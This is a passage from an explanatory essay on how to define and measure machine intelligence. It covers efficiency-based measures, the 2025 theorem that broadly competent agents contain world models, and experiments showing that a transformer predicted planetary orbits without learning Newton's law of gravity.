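Block's machine seems unintelligent partly because it is so wasteful. In 1995 Pei Wang defined intelligence as an agent's ability to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. This definition would exclude the machine, which doesn't adapt and whose makers have supplied all the answers and memory it needs. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Υ, wouldn't qualify either, because it has unlimited computing power.

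Ben Goertzel first defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, with no mention of resources. He later proposed a measure that also accounts for efficiency, in effect dividing an agent's success by the computing resources it uses. If one agent scores 0.9 using 1,000 units of computation and another scores 0.3 using 100, the results are 0.0009 and 0.003, so the second agent counts as more than three times as intelligent although it achieves a third as much. Dividing by resources makes sense when choosing a program to run on a small computer, but it is an odd way to compare intelligence.

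The result also depends on which resource is counted. A lookup table needs vast amounts of memory but very little time, since it only has to find the right entry. If the score were divided by running time, Block's machine would be among the most intelligent agents possible.

Legg and Hutter leave such conditions out, partly because a definition needn't mention limits that apply to every real agent. They do call efficiency, meaning the most intelligence for a given amount of computation, a key goal of research.

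Their argument from unavoidable limits suggests a better answer to Block than not caring how an agent works. If memory is always limited, no real agent can succeed over long histories in many rich environments by looking up its actions in a table. An agent that does succeed must use something much more compact. Broad success is then good evidence against Block's lookup-table explanation, although this inference relies on facts about memory, not on the definition of intelligence. The argument leaves open what the more compact thing has to be.

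### What competence requires

Understanding might consist of having a model of the world, which an agent can use to predict what its actions will do. Researchers have long disagreed about whether an agent needs one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it directly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of the world.

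By a world model they mean an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with a limit on the error. Their theorem assumes that:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent can see the whole state and has at least two actions.
- The agent takes a goal as an input, and always chooses the same action for the same goal and history.
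- For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen at some point and switching on the dishwasher in the next step. It can also be a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

The proof includes a procedure for extracting the model. Suppose a robot can press a worn button that opens a door 70% of the time, and a tester wants to learn that figure from the robot alone. The tester gives the robot a goal involving ten presses, which it can achieve in either of two ways: the door opens at most r times, or more than r times. The robot must commit to one, and the tester sees which. The tester repeats this for each value of r.

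A robot that chooses well will prefer "more than 6" (a 65% chance) to "at most 6" (35%), but "at most 7" (62%) to "more than 7" (38%). From this switch, the tester can infer that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. The tester never has to press the button, and can use the same method for every state, action and outcome.

An imperfect agent may change its choice at a slightly different point, so the estimate is less exact. If P is the true probability, the error is at most

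√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the worn button, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

An agent must have a fairly accurate model if it achieves even a tenth of the best possible chance of success on very long sequences. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the error at depth 101 can be almost five times that probability, even with δ = 0.1, so a competent agent may know nothing about a rare danger.

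Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. To reach a given state in one step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

They also tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's last assumption. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny, and no one could list all the states of the real world.

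### Extensions and limits of the theorem

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, so that the agent may act at random and may see only part of the state. For agents that act at random, δ must be below one half, because otherwise an agent could meet the standard without knowing anything about the button. It could toss a coin to choose between "at most r" and "more than r", then pursue its choice well. It would succeed half the time, which is always at least half the best possible chance. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem states.

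The theorem has had some influence on people who build agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites a proof from 2025, apparently this one, as establishing that general-purpose agents need world models, and trains a language model to simulate the environments agents work in. But Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the agent's policy contains a world model, so the theorem doesn't show that an agent needs a separate part that makes predictions. They also don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or anything deeper about what the agent knows.

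The theorem therefore doesn't answer Block or Searle. It depends only on which actions an agent chooses, so it also applies to a table with the right entries. A tester could question Block's machine about the button and recover the 70%. Searle's rulebook would also contain a model if it covered the right goals, but the person following it would understand no more than before. The theorem does show that an agent can't be broadly competent without the corresponding information about the world. That supports Legg and Hutter's view that behaviour reveals most of what matters about an agent, provided that one doesn't equate having information with understanding it.

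The theorem also does not apply directly to Υ or to the hypothesis that reward is enough. It concerns agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment on request. An agent that maximises a single reward has shown competence at only one goal. A squirrel that gets plenty of food may have a good model of the forest, but the proof guarantees this only if getting food requires the squirrel to be good at achieving a wide range of other goals.

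### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where the planets would be, but Newton found the law that explains their orbits and much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that can predict the planets' positions, as Kepler could, has also learned Newton's law.

Researchers trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It learned to predict the next position almost perfectly, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from repeating the planet's last position. The network had roughly one adjustable number for every 180 numbers in its training data, so it can't have worked by looking up stored orbits.

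Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet, and asked it to predict the force elsewhere. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A network that had learned this law from the orbits should have needed few examples, but its predictions were poor. They also used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best matched the predictions. It found a different nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

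The formulas are limited evidence, since a program that searches for a formula will find one even in bad predictions. Another objection to the test is that a planet's path around a much heavier sun is practically the same whatever the planet's mass, so not even Newton could have calculated the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues dealt with this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training examples. The masses don't change along an orbit, so the network only had to account for the distance, but it still failed.

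Their comparison method received the true masses, relative positions and velocities, and predicted each force from the two most similar examples. With this method, the search for a formula found Newton's law every time, even though copying from similar examples is close to what Block's machine does. A simple table succeeded where the network failed because it was organised by the right quantities. Since looking things up was enough, the network's failure wasn't due to the lack of a more sophisticated way of reasoning.

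The board game Othello gave a less one-sided result. Networks trained on records of games chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board from the moves, it often produced a wrong board on which the same moves were legal. It had apparently learned as much about the board as its original task required. This partial knowledge still helped with other tasks. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves correctly identified which player had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained only on the new task.

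Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the remaining forces without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. All three models must have been trained on many descriptions of Newton's law, so knowing a law in words didn't ensure that they recognised a case of it. The test used only five solar systems, and newer models might do better.

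*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed to learn about gravity, which it describes as unclear. Predicting the orbits may not have required knowledge of gravity. Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, and someone who knows the geometry of ellipses can continue an orbit without knowing about force.

### Two kinds of world model

The orbit experiments don't contradict the theorem, because the two papers use "world model" differently. Richens and colleagues mean any accurate way of predicting the next state. The orbit network predicts the next position very accurately, so it comes close to having a world model in their sense. Vafa and colleagues count a network as having learned a world model only if it also relies on the underlying quantities, such as mass and velocity, when it learns something new. *An Introduction to World Models for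 Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many other things, including video generators and learned simulators.

The network's failure fits Legg and Hutter's reply to Searle quite well. What the network lacked measurably affected its performance as soon as the task changed, so a measure that covered enough tasks would have detected the problem. Its high score on the original task did not reveal it. Vafa and colleagues found the problem because they already knew the law and could ask about forces, and they acknowledge that their method works only if the tester can specify the right model in advance. In a subject where nobody knows the law, a tester can only try a wide variety of new tasks and see where the agent fails.
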